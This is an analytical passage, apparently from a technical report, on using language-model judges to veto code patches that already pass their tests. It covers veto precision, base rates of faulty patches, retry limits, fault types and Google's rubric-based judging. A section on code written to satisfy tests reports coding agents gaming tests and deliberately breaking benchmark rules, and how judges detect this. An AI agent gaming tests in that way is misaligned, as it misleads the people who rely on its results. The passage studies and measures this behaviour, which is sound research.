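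These rates come from different studies and serve only as an illustration. Li's 22% is the share of all passing patches that the judge rejected, including faulty ones. If 11% of the passing patches were faulty and the judge caught 60% of those, it rejected about 17% of the correct ones, which raises the veto precision to 30% and lowers the break-even cost ratio to 2.3. The 40% miss rate comes from patches that had failed their tests. If the judge missed 60% of the faults that survive testing, with *r* still at 22%, the veto precision would be 18% and the break-even ratio about 4.5.

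The second case uses one set of patches throughout. Shi and colleagues at Google had people label 115 passing patches and found 44 valid and 71 invalid.

| Passing patch | Let through | Vetoed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 41 | 3 | 44 |
| Invalid | 22 | 49 | 71 |
| Total | 63 | 52 | 115 |

Here the veto precision is 94%, and validity among accepted patches rises from 38% to 65%. The judge rejects about 16 invalid patches for each valid one, so the veto is worthwhile even if accepting an invalid patch does only a tenth as much harm as rejecting a valid one. With only three rejections out of 44, the true *r* could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, but even at 18% the veto precision would be about 86%.

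Google's judge had lower error rates (*r* = 7%, *m* = 31%) than the judge in the first case, but most of the difference between the two cases comes from the number of faults that the tests had missed. The next table applies both judges' error rates to different shares of faulty code. "Break-even" is the value of *C_A*/*C_R* above which the veto improves decisions.

| Faulty share of passing candidates | First judge: veto precision | First judge: break-even | Google's judge: veto precision | Google's judge: break-even |
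|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 18 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 13% | 7.0 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 11% | 25% | 3.0 | 56% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 54% | 0.9 | 81% | 0.2 |
| 62% | 81% | 0.2 | 94% | 0.06 |

The weaker judge has higher veto precision where 62% of the code is faulty than Google's judge has where 11% is. A project with thorough tests needs a much more accurate judge to reach the same veto precision, because less of its passing code is faulty. If only 2% were faulty, even Google's judge would be wrong in five vetoes out of six. Part of the gap between 11% and 62% comes from different definitions of a fault, since a patch could be invalid under Google's rubrics even if it fixed the bug. A project should therefore decide what it counts as a fault before using a base rate measured elsewhere.

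The base rate also depends on the author of the code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used models of different strength to generate many solutions to short Python exercises, then ran the solutions that passed the ordinary tests against a larger hidden set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. If a team moves to a stronger agent and keeps the same tests, *p* will probably rise, and if the judge's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its vetoes will be right.

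### Why the error rates must come from passing candidates

All of these formulas define *r* and *m* on candidates that have passed their tests. Measuring *m* on other faulty code could give a misleading value, because faults that survive testing may be harder to see than faults that tests catch.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 faulty candidates, 800 with obvious faults and 200 with subtle ones. The tests let through 5% of the obvious faults (40 candidates) and 50% of the subtle ones (100 candidates). The judge misses 10% of obvious faults and 60% of subtle ones. Across all 1,000 candidates, it misses 200, or 20%. Among the 140 that pass the tests, it misses 4 obvious faults and 60 subtle ones, for a total of 64, or 46%. A team that measured *m* on all the faulty code would expect 28 faults to get through both checks, but 64 would.

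Medical statisticians know this problem well, because doctors often give a second test only to patients who tested positive on the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent of a veto the "AND" rule, under which a diagnosis is positive only if both tests are positive. For code, "positive" means acceptable. If the two tests err independently, the chance that both wrongly return a positive is the product of their false-positive rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* assumes independence and notes that this assumption is common partly because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on each other. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that without independence, the second test's error rates depend on the result of the first.

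The dependence can also help. According to Fanshawe and colleagues' review, the AND rule gives the fewest false positives when the two tests tend to be fooled by different cases. A judge that reads the requirement can notice a missing rule that no test covers, such as the tie-break in Candidate A, and may do so easily. Only measurement can settle which effect is stronger in a given project. The review also warns that adding a test under the AND rule usually makes positive results more reliable, but can make them less reliable when the tests are strongly dependent. For a judge used as a veto, that happens when *r* + *m* exceeds 100% on passing candidates, even if the same judge does well on code in general.

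Some direct evidence suggests that automated checks miss some of the same errors, although it compares judges with each other, not a judge with a test suite. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single verdict therefore did not help, and acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones.

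False-rejection rates also change from one sample to another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* compares evaluations of PATCH-SIM, an older filter for passing patches that does not use a language model. PATCH-SIM rejected none of 29 correct generated patches in its original evaluation, but 3 of 10 in a later one. Both samples are small, but a team that relied on the first result would have expected the filter to reject no correct patches.

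A project can estimate its own veto precision by running a trial in advisory mode, which is all the cost condition requires. Estimating *m* takes more work because developers also have to look for faults among the approvals. In the first worked case, only 6% of the approved candidates are faulty, so a sample of 100 approvals would contain about six faulty ones.

### Trying again after a veto

So far, a vetoed candidate has been discarded and not replaced. In practice, a coding agent can usually try again, and the simplest policy is to keep generating candidates until one passes both the tests and the judge.

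Assume that each attempt is independent of the last and has the same chance of being correct. The judge accepts a passing candidate with probability

```
s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)m
```

so the agent needs 1/*s* passing candidates on average before the judge accepts one. If only a share *t* of all attempts pass the tests, the average number of attempts is 1/(*t* × *s*). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive this result for any generator that retries until an imperfect checker accepts. They also show that the chance that the final candidate is correct equals the correct share of accepted code in the first formula above. Earlier rejections don't affect it, because each attempt starts afresh. Retrying therefore fills the gaps left by vetoes without making the accepted code any more or less reliable.

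In the first worked case *s* is 0.738, so a task takes 1.36 passing candidates on average. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent gets 940 correct results and 60 faulty ones, compared with 890 and 110 without a judge. Turning 50 faulty results into correct ones takes about 355 extra passing candidates, or about seven each. If half of all attempts fail the tests, producing seven passing candidates takes about fourteen attempts. The extra compute is small for short functions but can be large for long agent runs.

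Most projects limit the number of attempts. Iyengar's success formula covers this case. With at most *N* passing candidates per task, the chance of ending with a correct result is the correct share of accepted code multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, which is the chance that the judge accepts at least one. Applied to the first worked case, it gives these rounded results:

| Passing candidates allowed per task | Correct result | Faulty result | No accepted candidate |
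|---|---|---|---|
| One, without a judge | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| One | 69.4% | 4.4% | 26.2% |
| Two | 87.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Three | 92.4% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| No limit | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0% |

With this judge, an agent needs three passing candidates per task to deliver more correct results than it would without a veto. If a project allows only one or two, the veto reduces the number of faults but also the number of finished tasks.

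Iyengar found the same pattern in real patches, using 22 recorded attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks and the judge that Jain and colleagues had trained for them. With one attempt per task, rejecting every patch that the judge gave a probability below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected 23% of the correct patches. The best policy was to use no judge with one attempt, a lenient one with two and a stricter one with four or more. Unlike a veto rule, the judge saw patches whether or not they had passed the tests. The score also treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad, so no filter could have raised it with a single attempt. A project that suffers real damage from wrong patches might still prefer to use the filter.

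A similar effect appears in older repair tools, many of which produce a list of patches for each bug. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that, across ten tools, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases before filtering, 127 after filtering with PATCH-SIM, and 185 after filtering with PRISM. A filter can raise this number only by removing wrong patches ranked above a correct one, so, as with an agent, the gain depends on having a second candidate.

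### When attempts are not independent

Assuming that attempts are independent is too optimistic. Some tasks are much harder than others, and an agent that misreads a requirement once may well misread it again. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics, where a small model solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because there were about a third that it almost never solved. Coding agents also tend to get stuck on the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, including 26 that none of 175 submitted systems solved.

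In an extreme version of the first worked case, every passing candidate is correct on 890 of 1,000 tasks and faulty on the other 110. The judge has the same error rates as before and makes its errors independently on each attempt. If the agent retries until the judge accepts, every task eventually produces an accepted candidate, so the project ends up with 890 correct results and 110 faulty ones, the same as with no judge. As long as *r* and *m* are the same on every task, real projects fall between this 89% and the 94% that independent attempts would give.

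A limit on retries preserves part of the benefit. In the same example, allowing one passing candidate per task gives 694 correct results and 44 faulty ones, and allowing up to three gives 881 and 86. Each later attempt adds more faulty results than correct ones, and together they add 24 faulty and 9 correct.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect with ordinary unit tests as the only check. They gave a model one point for a correct solution, subtracted a fixed penalty for a faulty one that passed, and scored a task with no passing solution as zero. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even though the score ignored the compute used for each attempt. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard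 tasks, where passing solutions were more often wrong. The models are from 2024 and earlier, so the exact limits are out of date, but any retry loop with an imperfect check and tasks of uneven difficulty will have the same problem.

Repeated vetoes can also help a project decide where to send its reviewers. In the extreme example, 33 tasks have no accepted candidate after three tries. The agent always fails on 24 of those 33, compared with only 11% of all tasks, so after three vetoes in a row it makes more sense to give the task to a person than to let the agent try a fourth time.

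## Faults that passing tests leave behind

The arithmetic so far treats all faults alike, but a judge can catch a fault only if it has the necessary information. A forgotten case may be visible in the patch itself, but a patch that breaks another part of the program can look fine until someone reads that part. The table sorts the faults that survive testing by what a reader needs to see to find them. One patch can have several of these faults.

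| Fault | What a reader needs in order to see it |
|---|---|
| Untested input | The requirement, the code and an input that nobody tried |
| Hidden symptom | The cause of the bug, which often lies outside the patch |
| Damage elsewhere | The code that depends on the changed lines |
| Broken constraint | The constraint, which the issue may not mention |
| Code written to satisfy the tests | The requirement, and sometimes the tests or the record of the agent's work |

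### How many passing patches are faulty

The 11% in the first worked case comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied 877 passing patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark grades a patch using only the test files that the developers changed along with the official fix. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's test files, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

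They then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for cases where a patch and the official fix behave differently. PatchDiff traces which functions lead to the changed code, picks up to ten of them, and gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code. The model writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard unreliable ones. It found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

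A patch can differ from the official fix and still be right, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not settle the point on which the patch and the official fix differed. If the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260, about 74 are incorrect. Another 23 had failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff detecting a difference, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. This estimate is cautious because it counts none of the undecided patches as incorrect. If all of them were incorrect, the share would be about 31%.

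However, even 11% may be too high for a project considering a veto, because most projects run all their tests. Running all the developers' tests exposed 11 of the 22 incorrect patches. The other 11, scaled up in the same way, come to about 37 of the 809 patches that pass the full suite, or 4.6%. At that rate, only about one in eight vetoes by the judge in the first worked case would be right.

Later estimates are higher. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on patches from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, looked for counterexamples to patches by Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* covers patches that a small model wrote for SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks used for training.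 It counted a patch as wrong only if two language models rejected it and a script then demonstrated the error. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) covers short exercises. The researchers took solutions that had passed their tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with a much larger set of hidden tests.

| Source | Code | Passing candidates | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
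| Wang and colleagues | Three agents, SWE-bench Verified | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | Thirty agents, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | Not listed here | About 25% |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | A 9-billion-parameter model, SWE-Gym | 1,854 | 26.1% |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Several models, short exercises | 216 | 1.9% |

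The 11% and roughly 25% figures come from different methods, so the rise does not show that agents have become more careless. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as faulty only when a person was sure. Yu and colleagues counted any patch that failed a new test, after dealing with the overly strict tests in 53 tasks. Leaving out those tasks' new tests altogether lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%. Yu and colleagues also describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is a share of tasks. The share of correct patches that the new tests reject could be higher or lower.

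Harder tasks do not seem to have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the extra tests lowered the agents' average score by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The short exercises, by contrast, have so few faulty solutions that most vetoes would reject correct code.

### Untested inputs

Candidate A, the shop function that ignored ties, fails on an input that neither test supplied. Yu and colleagues give a real example from Django, a Python framework for websites. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. Simplified, the two versions are:

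```python
# An agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd

# The official fix
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Environment variables have to be strings, so the agent's version fails if the password is a number. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 wrong patches passed it. A reader who knows the rule about environment variables and thinks of a numeric password can see the fault from one line. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numbers. A judge that objected to this patch would be right by their tests, but its objection would look much like the invented requirement about negative numbers that led to Candidate B's rejection.

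Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the patches that only the new tests had rejected. They attributed 47 to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others, 7 to mismatched types, as in the password example, and 7 to errors at the edge of a range. A quick look for typical mistakes would reveal few of these faults. A judge has to work out what the code should do in cases the issue may barely describe.

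### Fixes that hide a symptom

Some patches stop the visible failure and leave its cause in place. Wang and colleagues describe one for SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy refused to create ordinary points and complained that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. In simplified form, the faulty check and two attempts to repair it look like this:

```python
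# Before
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    refuse_point()

# An agent's patch
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    refuse_point()

# The official fix
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    refuse_point()
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even when the imaginary part is zero. SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates therefore rejects ordinary points. The agent's patch skips the check in that mode, so SymPy accepts ordinary points but also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it should refuse. The patch looks reasonable to anyone who does not look up `im`. Wang and colleagues class it as a regression because SymPy used to refuse points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

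A patch for a crash in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can easily pass testing and leave the fault in place, because there is often only one test. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 kernel bugs that an automated tool found by sending the kernel unusual sequences of requests. Each bug comes with a crash report and a program that triggers the crash. A patch succeeds if the crash does not return in 25 runs of that program.

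An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes on its first attempt, but only 20% of its patches were equivalent to the developers' fix. Nearly three quarters of the patches that stopped a crash therefore differed from that fix, though many may still be valid, because two patches counted as equivalent only if they had the same structure and logic apart from variable names. Huang and colleagues treat 20% as a lower bound on the share of valid patches and 74% as an upper bound. Among the patches that stopped the crash but differed from the fix, they saw three recurring faults. Some patches exit a function early to avoid the failing check, some replace an error with a harmless-looking value, and some repair one variable but leave related ones inconsistent.

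A comparison in the same work suggests that hidden symptoms account for part of the gap. When agents using Gemini 3 Pro could run the crash program, the share of crashes they stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%. In another run, where the agents were told which files the developers had changed, they stopped fewer crashes (69%) but produced slightly more equivalent patches (17%).

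A language model decided which patches were equivalent, by majority over nine votes. Huang and colleagues checked it against 79 patches that people had labelled in earlier work. It recognised 20 of the 25 equivalent patches and wrongly classed 3 of the other 54 as equivalent, so it agreed with the human label 90% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, because they had picked the best of four models on those same 79 patches. The judge also saw the developers' fix, which a judge with a veto would not.

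### Damage elsewhere in the program

Of the 22 incorrect patches that Wang and colleagues found, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else. Another three made an unnecessary change that altered the program's behaviour. Six only partly fixed the bug, and two contained plain coding errors.

In one case, an agent changed how Django writes session data in an older format, and the existing function for reading that format could no longer read the data. The patch passed the tests SWE-bench had chosen but failed a test in another file, which SWE-bench never ran. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a fault that no existing test catches. A fix to Django's `escape()` function also requires a change to `urlize()`, which handles web addresses. A patch without the second change passes because the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`. A judge that reads only the patch would have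 no grounds to reject it, since it looks like a tidy change to one function.

The 26.1% figure for SWE-Gym includes only faults of this kind. The researchers confirmed a patch as wrong only if a script gave the same output on the original code and the official fix but a different output on the patch, which meant the patch had changed something that should have stayed the same. This method cannot detect incomplete fixes, because a script that exposes one gives different outputs on the original code and the official fix. The true share of wrong patches is therefore probably higher, and the two models' verdicts left another 37.3% undetermined. On 224 of 432 tasks, at least one passing patch was wrong.

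Unnecessary edits can be a sign that a patch is wrong. In 8 of Wang and colleagues' 22 incorrect patches, the fault came from a change with no counterpart in the official fix. A judge without access to that fix can still check whether the issue requires each edit, and examine the unnecessary ones most closely.

### Constraints that no test encodes

A patch can fix the bug, break nothing, and still violate a rule that matters to the project, such as keeping an old interface usable. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes such rules from reviewers' comments on real code changes. It has 303 tasks across 75 Python projects. Each task has a bug planted in a project where a similar rule made sense, with one set of tests for the bug and another for the rule.

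One task concerns a data library that silently accepts types of data it cannot store. The issue asks for an explicit error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. In simplified form:

```python
# Fixes the bug but breaks the constraint
raise NotImplementedError("Data type not supported")

# Satisfies both
raise NotImplementedError(f"Data type {dtype} not supported")
```

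Four models produced 644 patches that passed the tests for the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke the constraint, even though the agents had it in writing. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, broke it in 67 of 227 passing patches (30%). When He and colleagues withheld the constraint, about half of all passing patches broke it. Stating the constraint reduced the number of patches that fixed the bug from about 706 to 644, but raised the number that satisfied both sets of tests from 360 to 423.

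He and colleagues kept a task only if a natural-looking fix could pass the tests for the bug and still break the rule, so these percentages don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The differences between types of rule are more useful. GPT-5.5 broke 37% of the rules that required a fix to cover more than the reported case and 38% of those about releasing resources after use, but only 18% of those about telling a missing value from an empty one. The first two types require attention to code well beyond the line that failed.

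A judge can enforce such a constraint only if somebody supplies it or the judge can infer it from the project. Otherwise, the first version of the error message above is a correct answer to the issue, and vetoing it would be a false rejection. An obvious remedy is to give the judge the project's written rules for contributors, though He and colleagues did not test any judges.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

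Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, apply many such rules from memory. In a review exercise published in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, read 296 patches by five models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

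The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and said they would have merged only 68% of them. The researchers used this as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scored 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The baseline is uncertain because, with 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 54% and 80%.

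Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. The main reason they gave for each rejection was that the patch did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more were rejected only for poor quality.

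"Would not merge" is therefore a much broader verdict than "is faulty". A clumsy patch can be correct, and the maintainers rejected about a third of human patches that had already been merged. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after the first comments. Only rejections for not solving the problem or for breaking other code should count as faults. A team that scored its judge against all merge decisions would penalise it for accepting correct code in an unpopular style, and would probably end up with a judge that vetoes code over style.

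### Code written to satisfy the tests

An agent sometimes writes code that gets the tested answers right without solving the problem, or interferes with the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared two ways of detecting this on 154 hard programming problems. The first gave agents some of each problem's tests and ran their code on the rest. The second had language models read the final code. People reviewed whatever either method flagged.

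| Detection by a GPT-5 judge | Clear problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed submissions missed | 0 | 2 of 12 |
| Honest submissions flagged | 1 | 3 of 296 |

The clear problems exclude those whose tests contained a mistake or accepted only one of several valid answers. Several older models did about as well on the clear problems, although GPT-3.5 missed four cases.

The hidden tests were less specific to gaming. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test, but only seven of these were gamed. Of the rest, three used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, three were too slow and one had missed a case. Rejecting all fourteen would still have been right, because none was an adequate solution. But the hidden tests missed some shortcuts. Six of Claude Code's shortcut solutions to clear problems passed the visible tests, and three of those passed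 the hidden tests too. The GPT-5 judge had flagged those three, and people then confirmed its judgment.

The evidence for using the judge as a veto is thin. On the clear problems, only two blatantly gamed submissions from Codex and Claude Code passed the visible tests, and both failed the hidden ones. Nobody systematically reviewed the submissions that no method had flagged, so the judge may have missed more than the table shows. Gabor and colleagues also note that other researchers found judges considerably worse at detecting gamed submissions on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

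*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer audit of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, in which the judges saw the full record of each agent's work. One judge labelled each run, a second argued the opposite case, and a third settled disagreements. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the judges matched all 31. This comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, and a sample of 31 cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 10%.

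On SWE-Bench Pro, the judges confirmed deliberate violations on 24% of the tasks compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. A task counted if any passing attempt on it broke the rules, and the test environments differed, so the rates are specific to each setup. They also measure how the agent got its answer, not whether the code was correct. An agent that copied a solution it was not supposed to see may have submitted correct code, and a judge that reads only the code would have no reason to veto it.

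Judges can also recognise bad code but misjudge the motive. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that models often dismissed degenerate solutions as engineering deficiencies, even after a more direct prompt. This is a failure when monitoring agents for dishonesty, but it does no harm under a veto rule as long as the judge still rejects the code.

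### Better tests or a better reader

Many of these faults are cheaper to catch with tests. The easiest step is to run every test the project already has, which exposed half of the incorrect patches in Wang and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues wrote new tests, which exposed at least one wrong patch on 251 of 500 tasks, at a cost of about $5 for each of those tasks. Asking a model for additional tests accounted for 190 of the 251, tests aimed at plausible wrong patches added 53, and tests aimed at lines that had never run added 8. Once written, a test can also check every later candidate at almost no cost, while a judge has to read each one.

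Tests are particularly well suited to catching damage that a change does elsewhere in the program, because the old version shows what should stay the same. A tool can run both versions on many inputs and list the differences, and someone then only has to decide which ones the issue called for. Hidden tests are well suited to catching code that was written to satisfy the visible tests.

One limitation of the research results is that most of these tests came from models that had seen the official fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks checked only whether a generated test fails on the buggy program and passes on the official fix. A useful test must also accept other correct patches and reject wrong ones. Tests built around known errors can also be narrow. In the SWE-Gym study, 493 new tests derived from counterexamples caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches.

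Other faults depend on what the author of the issue wanted, and a test can catch them only after somebody has worked that out. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of their tasks unaided and 95% when it received a correct formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided. Only 56% of those specifications passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. A model that writes tests from a vague issue is likely to leave the same gaps.

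A judge is most useful when a requirement is written down but not tested, like the rule for ties that Candidate A ignored. The judge can then name an input for which the code breaks the rule, and a new test can confirm the objection and stay in the suite. A hidden symptom is harder, since the judge has to read enough of the program to find the cause. If the requirement is not written down, a judge can only guess. Wang and colleagues could not classify 51 of 77 patches, even though they had the issue, the code, the official fix and tests showing exactly how the patches differed. Cases like those should go to someone who can say what the program is meant to do.

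## Judges applied to patches that already pass

Program repair had filters for passing patches long before language models could read code, and like judges used as a veto, those filters could only discard patches. Opad ran each patched program on generated inputs and rejected the patch if the program crashed or misused memory, which removed 321 of 427 wrong patches in its evaluation, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presented PATCH-SIM, which rejected a patch if it changed the program's behaviour too much on tests that already passed, or too little on tests that had failed. It removed 62 of 110 wrong patches but also rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers.

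Neither filter used the bug report, but a language model can use it. Google and Meta have both tried using a language model to judge their repair agents' patches.

### A rubric for each bug

Shi and colleagues at Google studied bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect errors in a running program, such as using a variable before it has a value or two threads changing the same data at once. Each report comes with a test that reproduces the error. An agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs, and 504 of the 1,000 patches made the test pass. The researchers took up to three different passing patches per bug. Two bugs had none, which left 115 patches for 48 bugs, nearly all of them in C++.

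Before testing a judge, the researchers checked how well people could do the job. Three raters using their own rubrics agreed poorly on 52 passing patches (0.31, where 1 is perfect). When raters switched to a colleague's rubric, they agreed with their own earlier verdicts at only 0.35 to 0.49, while two raters using the same rubric agreed at 0.53 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a fix had to do, not what the code did.

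The researchers responded by giving everyone, including the judge, one rubric per bug:

1. A model reads the bug report and the official fix, and drafts a rubric with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.
2. A developer corrects the draft and gives a reason for each edit. Another developer confirms the edits.
3. The judge applies the corrected rubric to each patch.

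Both the drafting model and the judge were Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drafts were about 2,000 characters long, and the median correction amounted to 14% of the text. Developers deleted something from 39 of the 50 drafts and added something to only three. In 31 drafts they removed requirements that a correct fix need not meet, such as minimal changes or extra comments. In ten they loosened requirements that only the official fix would have satisfied, and in nine they corrected plain mistakes, including invented explanations of the bug.

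Three people then labelled each of the 115 patches using the corrected rubrics, without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed on 81 patches (70%) from the start and settled the other 34 by discussion. Agreement was similar in an older study described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and all five agreed on 62% of them.

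The judge's 25 errors were concentrated on the patches that had divided the raters:

| Patches | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed at once (81) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 8 of 46 (17%) |
| Raters had to discuss (34) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| All (115) | 3 of 44 (7%) | 22 of 71 (31%) |

Raters disagreed on 34 patches, most often because one of them had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, which happened on 15 patches. Shi and colleagues call the validity of the disputed patches controversial, and for some of them it was. The judge also overlooked a requirement in 10 of its 25 errors. Another nine errors concerned unnecessary changes, which the rubrics treated inconsistently, and six came from ambiguous wording. Checking each requirement separately in a second reading might prevent some of the errors caused by overlooked requirements.

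The judge had two advantages it would lack in ordinary use. Its rubric came from the official fix, and the raters who set the reference labels used the same rubric. A mistake in a rubric could therefore lead the raters and the judge to the same wrong label, which would not count as an error.

### What correcting the rubrics changed

When Shi and colleagues repeated the test with the uncorrected drafts, the judge recognized 66% of valid patches, down from 93%. The drafting model had been given one correct solution and had turned some of that solution's details into requirements, so the judge rejected valid patches that solved the problem differently.

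They also tried drafts written without the fixed headings, and a judge that saw the official fix instead of a rubric. The published precision and recall give these approximate counts:

| What the judge received | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 3 (7%) | 22 (31%) |
| Uncorrected rubric | 15 (34%) | 19 (27%) |
| Uncorrected rubric without fixed headings | 8 (18%) | About 35 (49%) |
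| Official fix, no rubric | 7 (16%) | 29 (41%) |

The judge accepted about as many invalid patches with the corrected rubrics (22) as with the drafts (19), so the counts don't support the researchers' claim that the developers' corrections also removed errors that had led it to accept invalid patches. The valid share of accepted patches rose from 60% to 65% only because the judge rejected fewer valid ones.

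Without the fixed headings, the judge accepted about half of the invalid patches, perhaps because a free-form draft can leave out the cause of the bug or a description of an unacceptable fix. Showing the judge the official fix did not help much either. A fix is one example of a correct answer, and the judge still has to work out which parts of it matter.

This suggests that, for a team that wants to use a veto, deleting unnecessary requirements from a drafted rubric is a good use of a developer's time. The work is quick, and it reduced false rejections from about a third to 7%. The rubric can also be reused for every later patch to the same bug, which matters when an agent submits twenty patches.

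### Why the judge rejected 219 passing patches

The researchers then ran the judge on all 504 passing patches. It rejected 219 of them, or 43.5%. They used a model to group the judge's explanations by theme:

| Main reason for rejection | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a requirement in the rubric | 60.6% | 133 |
| Failure to address the cause of the bug | 26.6% | 58 |
| Incomplete fix | 7.3% | 16 |
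| New problem introduced by the patch | 5.5% | 12 |

Shi and colleagues note that a patch that violates a rubric requirement may well fix the bug. The requirements covered coding style, design, speed and memory management. The sample rubric described earlier, for a variable with no starting value, requires the programmer to set the value in the class definition. Setting the same value in every constructor would also stop the error, but would violate the rubric. The other three reasons for rejection are closer to what most people would call a fault, and they account for about 86 rejections, or 17% of the passing patches.

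Maintainers who only want to stop faulty code could therefore mark each requirement in the rubric as grounds for either a veto or a comment. The judge could still point out old-fashioned memory management without blocking the patch.

In five cases, the judge's explanation mentioned compilation errors, although the patches had compiled and passed the test. The rubric required the patch author to update a header file (a file of shared declarations) and add the dependencies that the updated file needed. These patches did not use the header, so they did not need the dependencies, but the judge concluded from the missing dependencies that the code would not build. A program can catch this kind of mistake by checking the build log. If the log shows that the code compiled, a veto based on a compilation failure should not count.

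The judge can also reject every passing patch for a bug. With 20 attempts per bug, the agent produced at least one patch that passed the test for 96% of the 50 bugs, but the judge accepted a passing patch for only 80%. For eight bugs, it rejected all the passing patches. Without labels for all those patches, it is impossible to tell whether the judge was right to reject them.

### Meta's filter for unacceptable patches

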